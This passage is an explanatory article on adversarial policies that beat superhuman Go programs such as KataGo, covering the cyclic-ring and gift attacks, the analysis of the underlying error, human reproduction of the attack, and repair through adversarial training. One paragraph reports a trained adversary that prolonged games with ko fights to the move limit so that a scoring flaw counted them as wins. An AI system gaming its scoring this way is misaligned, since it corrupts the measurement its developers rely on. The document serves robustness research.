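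Another training run produced an adversary that won in a different way. It gets KataGo to build a cyclic group, a connected ring of stones around some of the adversary's stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it, often taking enough stones to decide the game at once. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, sometimes until one move before the capture, because its network incorrectly evaluates the safety of such groups.

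| Victim's visits a move | Passing rule | Games | Adversary wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | On | 1,048 | 100% |
| No search | Off | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | On | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Off | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | Off | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | Off | 50 | 72% |

The games with the rule switched off are an important control, because the adversary could have been exploiting the rule itself. The adversary did slightly better without the rule, so the error is in KataGo's play.

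Wang and colleagues estimate that this network is superhuman from about 128 visits a move. At 4,096 visits, the adversary's win rate of 97.3% puts the network's exploitability at 0.95 or more if the colours were evenly split. At ten million visits, which take over an hour a move on a fast home computer, the adversary still won 72% of its games against KataGo. The Clopper-Pearson interval for that win rate runs from 57% to 84%, so the adversary probably does win more often than it loses, but the apparent drop from 82% could be chance. The victim also spread its search over 1,024 parallel threads to finish in reasonable time. This usually weakens play somewhat, so the 72% may overstate the adversary's strength.

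Some of the adversary's defeats were also avoidable. It lost nine of its 50 games against KataGo with a million visits, and a Go expert found that it had held a winning position in five of them. In each of the five, the adversary's search modeled KataGo as playing without search and chose a move that let the ring escape. The recursive search found the right move in all five, sometimes by simulating only 10 visits for KataGo. If the adversary had won those games, its win rate would have been 92% instead of 82%.

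Training this adversary took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one V100 GPU. Training KataGo took at least 15,881 days by the same measure, so the adversary used at most about 14% as much computation. Much of the adversary's computation went to the victim's search in the later stages of training. The adversary trained on about a million games, less than 2% of KataGo's total.

### Exploiting an error or playing better

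An adversary can have a high win rate without having found a particular error. For example, a version of KataGo trained for longer could beat the original, but its wins would come from many small improvements. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for non-transitive results, in which the adversary beats the victim, the victim beats a third player, and the third player beats the adversary. An adversary with these results must be winning through something specific to the victim.

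The third player was Tony Wang, the study's lead author and a novice at Go. According to the team's page *Human games*, he beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points and the passing adversary by more than 250 points in both games. The cyclic adversary also played over 2,300 games against the public on an online Go server, where its rank settled around 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

A win rate of 97.3% corresponds to a lead of about 620 Elo points, so judged only by its games against KataGo, the adversary would be the strongest Go player in the world by a wide margin. Its losses show that it can do little besides capture the ring, and that it loses heavily when this fails. In two sample games on the team's website, it loses to KataGo with 4,096 visits by 155.5 and 231.5 points.

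One weakness in the comparison is that the adversary's search still predicted KataGo's replies when it played people. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of human opponents would have helped much, since the adversary also does poorly against some other KataGo checkpoints, but nobody tested this by training an adversary against a novice. The weakness matters little for the conclusion about KataGo, because a generally strong player would not need an exact model of a beginner to beat one.

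### Why self-play does not guarantee unexploitable play

The attack seems to conflict with mathematical results about self-play. In one idealized form, fictitious play, each player chooses the best response to the opponent's average play so far. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the players' average play converges to a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy and so neither can be exploited.

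Two rock-paper-scissors players who respond only to the opponent's latest choice will cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, and neither improves. In fictitious play, each player responds instead to the average of the opponent's past choices. The choices still cycle, but the share of each one approaches a third.

The theorem is true, but nobody can fully carry out the procedure it describes for Go. KataGo's training cannot compute exact best responses, has covered only a tiny part of the game, and relies mostly on games between closely related networks, which tend to share errors.

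Wang and colleagues cite a second argument for expecting robust play. Czarnecki and colleagues (2020) argue that games like Go become more transitive as players get better, so loops like rock-paper-scissors would be common among beginners and rare among experts. The adversary's wins show that this does not protect a strong player from a weak one with the right trick. They are weaker evidence against the claim about experts, because the adversary is not an expert by any other measure.

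### Adversaries in other games since 2025

More recent studies have trained opponents against self-play programs in other games, mostly on a much smaller scale. *GARIP* (2026) trained programs by self-play, froze them at several points, and trained a new opponent against each version. As self-play continued, the new opponent's win rate changed as follows:

| Game | Win rate against successive versions |
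|---|---|
| Connect Four | 90%, 82% |
| Othello | 97%, 93% |
| Hex | 93%, 93% |
| Animal Shogi | 52%, 35%, 28% |

Ordinary self-play made the program steadily harder to beat in Animal Shogi, a small version of shogi, but hardly helped in the other three games. *GARIP* attributes the difference to self-play converging in Animal Shogi but cycling in the others. The programs had trained only briefly (1,000 updates, or 10,000 in Hex), so the opponents' high win rates are not surprising, and training the programs for longer might lower them.

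*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) tested Solly, a self-play program for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, in a small three-player version. A trained opponent earned an average reward of about 1.0 against Solly after 10,000 training steps, and less against later versions. The reward may have fallen because Solly became less exploitable, or because its remaining errors became harder for an opponent to learn to exploit.

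True best responses can be computed exactly only in small games. *NashPG* (2025) did this for two simple poker games and for versions of Hex and tic-tac-toe with hidden moves. In larger games, it trained a new opponent for 10,000 updates each time. Using the same training budget makes the programs easier to compare, but the result measures how quickly an opponent can learn to exploit them, which is not quite the same as exploitability.

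None of these studies attacked a superhuman program in a large board game, so it remains uncertain how typical KataGo is. Wang and colleagues say that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and suggest trying the same attack on strong programs for other games.

### Errors that an adversary does not find

Training rewards the adversary for winning, and one reliable trick is enough to win. Once the passing attack won 99.9% of games, further training could hardly improve the win rate and was unlikely to produce a different attack. The cyclic attack appeared only after Wang and colleagues had blocked the passing attack. A later adversary, trained against a KataGo network that had learned from cyclic positions, won with a third trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no apparent reason, according to the team's website. A successful adversary therefore reveals one systematic error but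 not how many others exist.

The easiest error for an adversary to learn may be one that the tester introduced. In one run, the adversary started from an early KataGo checkpoint instead of random parameters. It learned to set up seki, a standoff in which whoever plays first loses their stones. KataGo should have passed, but the passing rule forbade it, so KataGo had to destroy its own position. The adversary consistently beat KataGo with the rule in place but lost without it.

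The attacks also work only under narrow conditions. As the passing adversary trained against the 2022 KataGo network, its win rate against an older checkpoint fell to about 22%, even though that checkpoint was weaker and lost to random moves near the edge. The cyclic adversary won only on boards of at least 12 × 12, where there is room to build the ring. A tester who used a 9 × 9 board to save time would have missed the error.

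These simulations can require enormous computation. Training the cyclic adversary would have taken about six years on one V100 GPU. It won 65% of its games against KataGo with 4,096 visits after a third of that training, and 94% after a little more than half. A tester with a tenth of the computation might have seen only defeats and could not have known whether to continue. The learning curve still shows something about how hard an error is to find. In Leduc poker, a small poker game, Timbers and colleagues compared a player that always folds with one that approximates perfect play. The two were almost equally exploitable, at 1 and 1.01, but the adversary took much longer to learn to exploit the second.

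Some searches take less computation than training an adversary. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that trains no adversary and works with any kind of program. It searches for a varied collection of situations in which the program does badly. This variety is an advantage over an adversary that learns only one way to win. But MADRID searches for difficult situations directly, while a trained adversary also has to bring them about against a program that is trying to win. Only the adversary's wins therefore prove that an opponent can reach the error in a real game.

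## Finding the kind of error behind a lost game

To get from one loss against an adversary to a class of errors, investigators find the losing move, change the position one feature at a time, and check whether the same feature makes other programs fail. They need these steps because the game record doesn't show which feature of the position caused the error. A game of 300 moves has many features, and most have nothing to do with the loss. The cyclic attack on KataGo shows the uses and limits of this method.

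### One game in stages

A strong Go player on Wang and colleagues' team analysed the adversary's games move by move. In a typical one, KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits a move:

| Move | Stage |
|---|---|
| 9 | White, the adversary, has opened with poor moves. KataGo already puts its own chance of winning above 90%. |
| 20 | White starts a small square group in one quarter of the board. By normal judgement this group is dead. |
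| 20–74 | White plays mostly near the edges and leaves the centre to Black. |
| 74 | White begins to surround the black stones around the square group. Over the next hundred moves, these black stones join into a ring. |
| 189 | White plays the move after which Black can no longer save the ring. |
| 298 | The game ends with a win for White. |

Until move 189, Black could have saved the ring with a simple move and won by a huge margin. The analyst thought that even someone who had played for only a few months might have found that move.

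Wins alone could give a misleading picture of the attack, so the analyst also studied ten games the adversary lost. All ten contained a ring or a ring with one stone missing. In four, the adversary could have captured the ring at once or on its next turn, but let it escape. In the other six, KataGo broke out by capturing some of the surrounding stones or connecting the ring to another group. Most of these moves were ordinary for a player finishing off a won game, so they are poor evidence that KataGo had evaluated the danger correctly.

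Games from earlier in the adversary's training show that KataGo's network also misjudges groups that are short of liberties but are not rings, though search corrects these errors more easily than errors about rings. After about 220 million training steps, the adversary was capturing large groups that were short of liberties, most of which were not rings. This worked against KataGo without search but almost never against KataGo with 4,096 visits. From about 270 million steps the adversary mostly attacked rings, and it began to beat KataGo with search only near 500 million steps, when its traps took more moves to close.

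### From the drop in value back to the mistake

KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays above 99% for most of these games and often collapses only one move before the capture. Sometimes it swings back and forth before settling on a loss, as it did during a ko fight between moves 248 and 272 of one randomly chosen game. The adversary's estimates changed more slowly and were less confident.

The drop in value comes too late to identify the mistake. To measure the delay, the analyst took 25 games from each of two matches, found the last position in each game from which KataGo could still win, and counted the moves from there to the capture. The average was 6.4 moves when an earlier version of the adversary played KataGo at 1,600 visits, and 8.4 when the final version played it at ten million visits. A difference this large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. The final adversary's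 traps are harder to find by search because the capture lies further ahead.

These last-chance positions also help explain why the adversary wins less often when KataGo searches more. Extra search might improve KataGo's judgement of rings, or it might only make KataGo build fewer of them. To test which, the analyst chose ten positions where the ring was already on the board and KataGo had made a mistake with 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, KataGo preferred a winning move in eight of them, a losing move in one and an inconclusive move in one, so search does improve its judgement. But in five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits a move, it still preferred a losing move after a billion visits.

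### Changing one stone

The ring seems to cause the loss in these games, but each game also contains a small inner group, an encirclement and a large black lead. Wang and colleagues separated the ring from these other features by comparing pairs of nearly identical positions. They changed the colour of one stone or of two adjacent stones, or moved one stone by one point, so that the ring was complete in one position and broken in the other. The changes did not affect who was winning, which groups were alive or what the best moves were, but many KataGo networks evaluated the two positions very differently.

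Wu, KataGo's creator, made similar edits and described them in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an essay about the attack. When he cut the ring but kept the inner group enclosed, the wrong evaluations consistently disappeared. It made no difference whether most of the ring's liberties lay outside it or between it and the inner group.

The essay questioned whether the ring could be the whole explanation, since KataGo solves simpler problems where a group has inside liberties. Wu replied that this supports his view, because if KataGo handles inside liberties correctly without a large ring and fails with one, the ring is what matters. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, cause no trouble because they are extremely common in training and a few layers of the network can recognise them.

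These comparisons show that the lost games share a systematic error, in which the network misjudges the safety of a large group that forms a loop around enemy stones. A tester can use this description to construct new positions and predict which ones KataGo will get wrong.

### Inside the network

Researchers can also use position pairs to look for where in the network the evaluations separate. Each main layer of the 2022 KataGo network produces 256 channels, each a map with one number, called an activation, for every point on the board. Wang and colleagues subtracted the activations for the broken ring from those for the complete one. The differences were unremarkable through layer 25. In layer 26, two or three channels differed strongly across the entire board, although only one stone had changed.

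Further comparisons tested whether these channels respond to rings or to any small change:

- When the ring was already broken and the change had nothing to do with it, the channels showed no unusual difference.
- When the ring was complete but safe, they differed less strongly.
- The same channels also changed between the 2022 network and a later one that had trained on ring positions.

This is good evidence that the channels are connected with the error, but the error may not begin there. When the team compared nine versions of the network on a ring position, the two that had trained on rings diverged clearly from the others around layer 21, so the wrong judgement could form gradually and become most visible in layer 26. The team also compared activations without altering them. Replacing the activations in these channels and checking whether the evaluation improves would test cause more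 directly. The analysis also rests on only a few pairs of positions.

### A person repeats the attack

The adversary might have been winning through some exact arrangement of stones that affects KataGo's network but means nothing to a person. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the team, tested this by studying the adversary's games and then playing the attack himself, without a computer's help. His method has four parts:

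1. Build a small group in an area that the opponent will control.
2. Let the opponent surround it, or lure the opponent into doing so, until the surrounding stones form a ring.
3. Surround the ring loosely from outside.
4. Make the capture certain before the opponent defends, while keeping enough territory elsewhere for the capture to decide the game.

Pelrine beat JBXKata005, a customized KataGo that was then the strongest program available on the KGS Go server, in 14 of 15 games. The Clopper-Pearson interval for his win rate runs from 68% to 99.8%. He also won when he gave the program handicaps of three, five and nine stones. A human professional given nine stones would be practically certain to beat any opponent. In the nine-stone game, Pelrine had surrounded the ring by move 141. The encirclement was full of weaknesses, but the program exploited none of them and resigned after move 227.

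He also beat KataGo when it used 100,000 visits a move and a newer network that, according to *Human games*, should be at least as strong as the 2022 one. The inner group was in place by move 36 and the encirclement by move 122. KataGo resigned at move 210, when the ring could no longer escape.

Pelrine's method worked in games that developed differently each time, which shows that the error does not depend on exact positions. His wins also show that an attacker does not need to query the victim's network. The method still requires skill. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* rates Pelrine at about sixth amateur dan, roughly comparable to an international master in chess, and warns that most readers could not repeat his wins.

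### The same failure in other programs

Without retraining, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. In the discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, the adversary's creators explained that even such low rates are informative, because a player who scored 3.5% against the world's top-ranked human would be among the 250 best players in the world, but the adversary loses to a novice. The game records show that it won these games by capturing rings too.

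Other tests show that the low rates understate the problem. Pelrine beat Leela Zero when it used 100,000 visits a move, and won six of nine games when it used 4,096. Wu entered ring positions into Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo (another independent program built on AlphaZero's method), and all three misjudged them badly. Other players have used the attack successfully against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and the Chinese program FineArt.

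Different teams trained these programs, so neither an accident in KataGo's training nor the extra inputs and outputs that distinguish it from AlphaZero can explain the error. A shared cause is more likely. But the programs with published designs share at least four things: convolutional networks, training by self-play, tree search, and a game in which large rings are rare. Since these programs all fail in the same way, finding out which of the four matters requires changing one and keeping the others the same.

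### Counting liberties around a ring

Wu's explanation starts from the fact that a convolutional network passes information only between neighbouring points, so information about a distant liberty has to travel along a group from stone to stone. KataGo's inputs mark groups with one, two or three liberties, but the network has to estimate larger numbers itself. Wu suggests that it learned a simple local rule, in which it takes the count arriving at each stone from one side, adds that stone's liberties and passes the total to the other side.

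Suppose a group of 20 stones has three liberties in total. If the stones form a line, the counts stop at the two ends and each stone's total is three. If they form a ring, there are no ends to stop the counts, so after 20 steps every liberty has reached every stone from both directions, and each stone's total is at least six. After 40 steps, about the depth of the 2022 network, the total is at least 12, so a group close to capture would seem to have plenty of liberties.

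A correct rule would have to keep track of which stones it had already counted. Learning it would take more of the network's capacity and bring little benefit in training. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in question occur naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand, so the faulty rule is almost always right. In early 2023 he was more than 70% confident that the combination of convolutional networks and scarce examples was the main reason for the error.

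The explanation fits the single-stone comparisons well. Breaking the ring would let the count end, and the evaluation does become correct, even though the true number of liberties has not changed. But the comparisons would also fit any other rule that fails on rings. Nobody appears to have found the repeated count in KataGo's activations, so the mechanism remains a hypothesis.

### A Go program without convolutions

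If the explanation depends on convolutions, a network without them should be able to avoid the error. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a vision transformer, which does not have to pass a liberty count from stone to stone. The network has 16 layers and divides the board into squares of 2 × 2 points.

The network started from random parameters and trained only on games it played against itself. With 32,768 visits per move, it had an estimated Elo rating of 3,863, just below the highest rating any human had reached. With 65,536 visits, it reached ninth place on the KGS server and won two of three games against professionals. It lost the other after misplaying the flying dagger opening, a known weakness of earlier programs.

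The original adversary, which had never played a transformer, won 2.5% of its games against this program at 512 visits. An adversary trained further against the program won 78% of its games at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the program at that setting, and found this attack the easiest of those he tried in the study.

Adapting the adversary took 73% as much computation as training the transformer, and the total, including the original adversary's training, was more than four times as much. This matters for judging how easy the program is to attack, but not for the question about convolutions, because the adversary still won by capturing rings.

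One game on the project's page *Vision transformer* shows that a sensible defence does not always prevent the error. The program completed the ring at move 248 and captured the enemy stones inside it at move 255, which would normally make the ring safe. The adversary then built a new group in the empty space. By move 283 the program could no longer save the ring, and the adversary captured it at move 335.

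A transformer with only 16 layers might simply be too shallow to analyse a full board. If so, it should do better on small boards, but it was still vulnerable on 13 × 13. Tseng and colleagues also constructed a ring position by hand on an 11 × 11 board:

| Position | True winner | Visits | White's estimated chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete ring | Black | 512 | 79.9% |
| One stone swapped, ring broken | Black | 512 | 1.7% |
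| Complete ring | Black | 2,048 | 6.5% |

The first two estimates are averages over ten trials. The transformer fails the same single-stone comparison as KataGo, but on this small board four times as much search corrects the error.

For comparison, the team trained a small convolutional network with the same settings. The adapted adversary beat this network too, so its attack was not specific to transformers. Both networks became more vulnerable to the original adversary as they grew stronger. The convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower level of play, which suggests transformers may be slightly more resistant at equal strength.

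The experiment shows that a Go program can make this error without convolutions. Wu may still be right about how convolutional networks make it, because the transformer may have learned a different faulty rule. The network's design may also matter. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* tested a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. This network evaluated rings more accurately than a purely convolutional one, and an early version of the study, *ResTNet* (2024), reports that the mixed design greatly reduced the cyclic adversary's average success rate, which had been 70.44%. The mixed network was still vulnerable.

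### Self-play as the remaining suspect

Convolutions have been ruled out as a necessary cause, so Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the likely remaining candidate. If neither copy of the program can attack a ring, the rings that arise are seldom captured, and the value function learns to rate them as safe.

The evidence for this is mostly indirect. The transformer and KataGo have more in common than self-play, including their inputs, kinds of output and tree search. The team does not rule out that the cause lies in deep learning more generally, or that a much deeper transformer or another design would avoid the error.

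The mixed-network study suggests that the error may come from the positions a network trains on rather than from self-play itself. According to Tseng and colleagues, the study's networks learned from recorded games by people and convolutional programs, not from their own self-play. If the purely convolutional network in that study also misjudged rings, a network can acquire the error without self-play, as long as it learns from games that contain few captured rings. Wu's experience with KataGo supports this. He kept training the network by self-play but began starting a small share of the games from ring positions, and over the first two months its evaluations of many such positions changed dramatically.

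Scarce examples and a network design that makes rings hard to learn could also reinforce each other. One participant in the discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* imagined a network that could not learn the general idea of a ring. It might learn to avoid rings in one corner, then lose to rings in another and forget the first lesson while learning the second. Self-play would repeat this cycle because the network could not represent the solution that would end it.

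Several experiments could separate these explanations. One would train two otherwise identical programs and give only one a steady supply of ring positions. Another would replace self-play with a varied population of opponents, or with the methods DeepMind used for the board game Stratego, which are designed to produce unexploitable play. Tseng and colleagues propose such alternatives but did not test them, and nobody appears to have trained a superhuman Go program with them. The KataGo project has since released transformer networks, which AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* describes as significantly stronger, with fewer misreadings in complicated fights. Nobody appears to have published a test of how well these networks evaluate rings.

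### Are such programs superhuman?

The attack also started an argument about whether a program that a skilled amateur can beat should be called superhuman. Wang and colleagues use the word to describe average strength. They estimate the 2022 KataGo network's rating at about 4,500 with 512 visits a move, over 600 points above the top-ranked human. They reached this estimate by comparing KataGo with other programs step by step, starting from ELF OpenGo's 20 wins in 20 games against four leading professionals. This method assumes that strength is transitive, so the estimate holds only for ordinary games.

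*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues instead that a program is not superhuman if strong human players can reliably beat it. Critics called the title misleading because people learned the strategy from an adversary trained with a substantial fraction of the computation used to train KataGo. The author replied that chess players also prepare with computers, and that a player who used one to find a flaw in Magnus Carlsen's favourite opening and then won with it would still deserve credit for the win.

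This reply is convincing about who won the games, since Pelrine had to understand the idea and carry it out alone. But it doesn't show that KataGo is weak in games where nobody uses the attack. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), published by the team's research organization, FAR AI, states that a program can usually surpass the best professionals and still do worse than an amateur in some situations.

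Tseng and colleagues propose a stricter standard, which they call human robustness. In their test, an observer who knows everything about a game may hand some of the program's decisions to a person of ordinary skill, without telling that person what will happen next. The program fails if the person would consistently and deliberately get a substantially better result. KataGo clearly fails, because an amateur asked to move at the right moment could almost always save the ring, usually by capturing the stones inside it. The standard does not require perfect play, since mistakes that no ordinary player could correct do not count.

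These meanings of strength can differ greatly, as two handicaps show. Shin Jin-seo, the best human player, received a two-stone handicap when he beat KataGo by ordinary play in July 2026. Pelrine, a much weaker player, had given an earlier version of KataGo a nine-stone handicap and won by attacking a ring of its stones.

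## Repairing an error and testing again

Once testers can describe a systematic error, developers can try to remove it by training the network on examples of it, and the result also tests the description. A network that learns what the examples have in common should improve on every position with that feature, including new ones. If it learns only the examples and very similar positions, the error remains, and an opponent can trigger it with slightly different moves.

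### Old adversaries and new ones

The easiest check after a repair is a rematch with the adversary that exposed the error. If the adversary still wins, the repair has failed, but a loss is much weaker evidence that the repair worked. The adversary's games reach a narrow set of positions, many of which may resemble the training examples. It also plans its moves by predicting the old network's replies, and any further training changes those replies. The adversary can therefore stop winning even if the network still misjudges the trap.

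A more demanding check is to train a new adversary against the repaired network. The tester can start from the old adversary, which saves computation but makes a variation on the old attack more likely. Starting from an earlier stage of that adversary's training makes other attacks more likely. If the new adversary wins by exploiting the same feature, the repair was too narrow. If it wins by exploiting a different error, the first error may still be there but be harder to exploit. If it loses, the repair may have worked, or the adversary may have needed more training.

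### KataGo's training on ring positions

KataGo's developers began adding positions with cyclic groups to its training run in December 2022. Tseng and colleagues report that, at first, 0.08% of self-play games started from handwritten positions based on the original adversary's strategy. Go players online then found other kinds of cyclic group that KataGo misjudged, and adding these raised the share of games started from such positions to a few tenths of a per cent. The network played the positions out against itself and learned from the results, without the correct answers that oracle labels gave the Connect Four and Chomp programs.

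If Wu is right that such rings arise naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand, the first seeded games alone, with a share of only 0.08%, increased the number of rings by at least 80%. Even so, the original adversary's win rate dropped sharply only after several hundred million training steps.

By May 2023, KataGo no longer lost to the original adversary, though the version retrained by Wang and colleagues still won 47% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues continued training that version against successive KataGo networks as the project released them. Their target was the strongest network of December 2023, which had trained on rings for about a year. The adversary eventually won 65% of its games against that network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536.

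This adversary put nearly the same shape of stones inside the ring every time. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the repair left fewer kinds of ring that worked, so the adversary had to specialise. The attack was also harder for a person to copy. According to the team's page *Positional adversarial training*, Pelrine needed over 20 attempts to beat the December network this way at 512 visits. In the game he won, his last threat was to cut off a tail of KataGo's stones, and the same move took a liberty from the ring. KataGo gave up the tail, then played elsewhere when it had one more chance to save the ring.

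### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues trained a second adversary against the December 2023 network, this time starting from an early version of the original adversary that did not yet attack rings. It won 91% of games at 512 visits by exploiting a different error. KataGo gives it two stones for no reason, in a sequence that Go players call sending two, returning one:

1. KataGo has a single stone next to a group of the adversary's that is as good as dead. It adds a second stone, which leaves the pair with one liberty.
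2. The adversary fills that liberty and captures both stones.
3. KataGo now needs to recapture the adversary's new stone by playing where its own first stone stood. The board would then look exactly as it did before step 1, so the superko rule forbids the move.

The adversary uses the delay to make a second eye, which brings its dead group back to life. KataGo could lift the ban by first making a threat elsewhere that the adversary has to answer, since the exchange would change the board. The attack therefore works best when KataGo has few such threats.

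In one of the games on *Positional adversarial training*, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. It first offered two stones at move 206, when doing so was harmless. At move 263 the adversary made an eye at the top of the board, so any later offer there would save the adversary's group. KataGo made one at move 344 and another on the left side at move 366, which decided the game.

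Tseng and colleagues find the gift strange because KataGo trained with superko rules and receives an input that marks the moves they forbid. But the forbidden recapture comes two moves after the gift, so the input presumably marks nothing when KataGo makes the mistake. The rule also cannot be the whole explanation, since the gift would gain nothing without it.

More search protects KataGo fairly well. The adversary wins less often when KataGo uses many visits, and Pelrine could reproduce the attack only when KataGo used a single visit. In several attempts at 256 and 512 visits, he set up the right positions, but KataGo did not offer the stones.

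The gift adversary also provides direct evidence that a rematch is a weak test. It did well only against KataGo networks close to the one it had trained against, but when Wu entered positions from its games into older networks, they misjudged those positions too. The older networks had the same error, even though this adversary could not lead them into it.

Training the adversary also exposed a flaw in the test set-up. The adversary learned to use ko fights to prolong games to the 900-move limit, when the training software scored the board as it stood. It could therefore win games it would have lost if play had continued. When Tseng and colleagues counted games that reached the limit as losses, the share of such games fell from 59% to 22%, and a larger penalty reduced it to zero.

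### A second repair

In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from both adversaries to the training data. Rematches against a May 2024 network suggested that this worked. The gift adversary lost all 200 games at 512 visits, which puts its win rate below about 1.5% by the 3/n rule. The ring adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%.

Tseng and colleagues then went back to Wang and colleagues' retrained adversary and trained it against the May 2024 network. The extra training took the equivalent of 293 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.7% of the computation that had gone into the network. The table compares the results for ring attacks:

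| Network under test | Adversary trained against | Visits | Adversary wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | The same network | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | The same network | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Networks from August to December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Networks from August to December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | Networks from August to December 2023 | 4,096 | 3% |
| May 2024 | The same network | 4,096 | 75% |
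| May 2024 | The same network | 65,536 | 56% |

The 3% and 75% figures are the most informative to compare because the network and the number of visits are the same. A tester who only replayed the old match would have concluded that KataGo was nearly safe from ring attacks.

The adversaries had different amounts and kinds of training, so the rise from 47% to 75% does not mean that the repairs made KataGo worse. Tseng and colleagues stopped training the last adversary while it was still improving, because games against a victim with more search had come to require too much computation. The repairs did make the attack harder, since even the most successful new adversary won less often than the original had against the unrepaired network.

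The new adversary builds a larger, more oblong ring. It won 35% of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, although it had never trained against that network. The adversary trained against networks of that period won 27%. The weakness to larger rings therefore existed before the second repair and remained after it. Pelrine also found this version much easier to learn. He beat the December network at 4,096 visits after two failed attempts.

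Nobody appears to have trained a new gift adversary against the May 2024 network. For that error, only the weaker check is available.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers could repair each weakness only after someone had found it, often months later. Tseng and colleagues tried to speed this up by training a network and an adversary in turn, beginning with the 2022 KataGo network and the original cyclic adversary. Each of the nine rounds had two stages:

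1. Train the network until its win rate against the latest adversary levels off. It plays 18% of its games against a frozen copy of that adversary and the rest against itself.
2. Freeze the network and train the adversary against it, until the adversary wins most games at a chosen number of visits or uses up its computing budget.

Tseng and colleagues aimed for 10% of the training data to come from games against an adversary. This was a compromise, because in preliminary tests the network often became much weaker at ordinary Go when the share was 20% or more, and it learned to defend itself more slowly when the share was 5% or less. To reach 10% of the data, they needed about 18% of the games to be against an adversary, since the network learns only from its own moves in these games and each one therefore provides half as much policy data as a self-play game.

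In every round, the network quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the latest adversary at 256 visits, and it kept beating the earlier ones. But its win rate rarely reached 100%, even though the adversary played very weak Go apart from the trap.

Over the nine rounds, training the network took 282 V100 days and training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. The network probably needed less because it only has to learn from examples of an attack that already works, while the adversary has to discover one.

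The repair also made the network somewhat weaker in ordinary play. The unrepaired 2022 network won 66% of games against the final version when both used 4,096 visits, which corresponds to a lead of about 115 Elo points. The adversary games may not be the only cause, because Tseng and colleagues had switched off several features of KataGo's usual self-play to keep the experiment simple.

All nine adversaries attacked rings and differed mainly in the stones inside. One built a very large inner group, some relied on ko fights, and the last made a small diamond that KataGo enclosed in a square. A person who can defend against one of these attacks can almost certainly defend against all of them, but the network had to learn them one at a time.

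The ninth adversary won 59% of games against the final network at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536, although it had never trained against a network using more than 512 visits. But the adversaries from rounds five, six and eight won few games once the network had 16 or more visits, so a tester who stopped after round eight might have concluded that the repair had worked. The ninth adversary trained for about three times as long as the eighth and beat the networks from all nine rounds.

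Tseng and colleagues also trained a separate adversary against the final network only, because an outside attacker would not have the networks from the earlier rounds to practise on. This adversary again started from the early version that did not attack rings, but it still learned to attack them. It gets KataGo to build a ring that includes several bamboo joints, pairs of stones facing each other across a gap, which are normally impossible to cut. Near the end it threatens to cut one. KataGo protects the joint, but this fills the ring's last spare liberty, and the adversary captures the whole ring on the next move. KataGo could have saved the ring by capturing any of several loose stones.

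This adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. A second one, which started from the finished cyclic adversary, won 91% and 5%. The final network was therefore harder to attack at high visits than the original had been, at least for someone without the intermediate versions. It is uncertain how much harder, because although both adversaries had stopped improving, the original cyclic adversary had also made little progress for a few hundred V100 days before it suddenly learned to beat KataGo with search. A successful attack at high visits does exist, since the ninth adversary won 42% of its games there.

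### Three measures of robustness

A single win rate is not enough to measure how well a repair has worked, so Tseng and colleagues define three measures. The first, human robustness, compares the program with an ordinary player. KataGo failed this comparison before the repairs. The repaired networks also failed it, because an amateur could have saved the ring in every attack the researchers tested and would not have offered the gift.

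Training-compute robustness is the least computation anyone would need to train an adversary that wins a chosen share of games, without using more computation per move than the program. Nobody can try every training method, so each successful adversary gives only an upper limit. Dividing by the cost of training the program makes the results comparable:

| Repaired network | Adversary | Wins | Adversary's training as a share of the network's |
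|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Gift | 91% at 512 visits | 6% |
| May 2024 | Large ring | 56% at 65,536 visits | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 42% at 65,536 visits | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Bamboo joints | 81% at 512 visits | 5% |

This share cannot exceed 100% for a win rate of 50%, because an attacker could repeat the program's own training and get an equal opponent. The shares also depend on which training is counted. The 9% includes training the older adversaries that the new one builds on, so someone who already had Wang and colleagues' retrained adversary needed only the extra 0.7%.

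The third measure, inference-compute robustness, is how fast the program's results against an adversary improve as it searches more. For comparison, Tseng and colleagues had each program play a copy of itself with a fixed number of visits. If the program needs more search to beat the adversary than to beat its copy, it lacks this kind of robustness. All the repaired networks failed this test against their strongest adversaries. They did fairly well against the gift and bamboo-joint adversaries, but those adversaries took little compute to train and exploited mistakes that an amateur would avoid. A program can therefore look robust by this measure and fail the other two.

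### More varied opponents

Each round of Tseng and colleagues' procedure taught the network to answer essentially one attack, whereas training against a population of opponents could expose it to many at once. Czempin and Gleave (2022) tested this idea in two simulated games in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*. New adversaries needed more training to exploit a victim trained against a population, and larger populations gave more protection. The victims were still exploitable, and the games were far simpler than Go.

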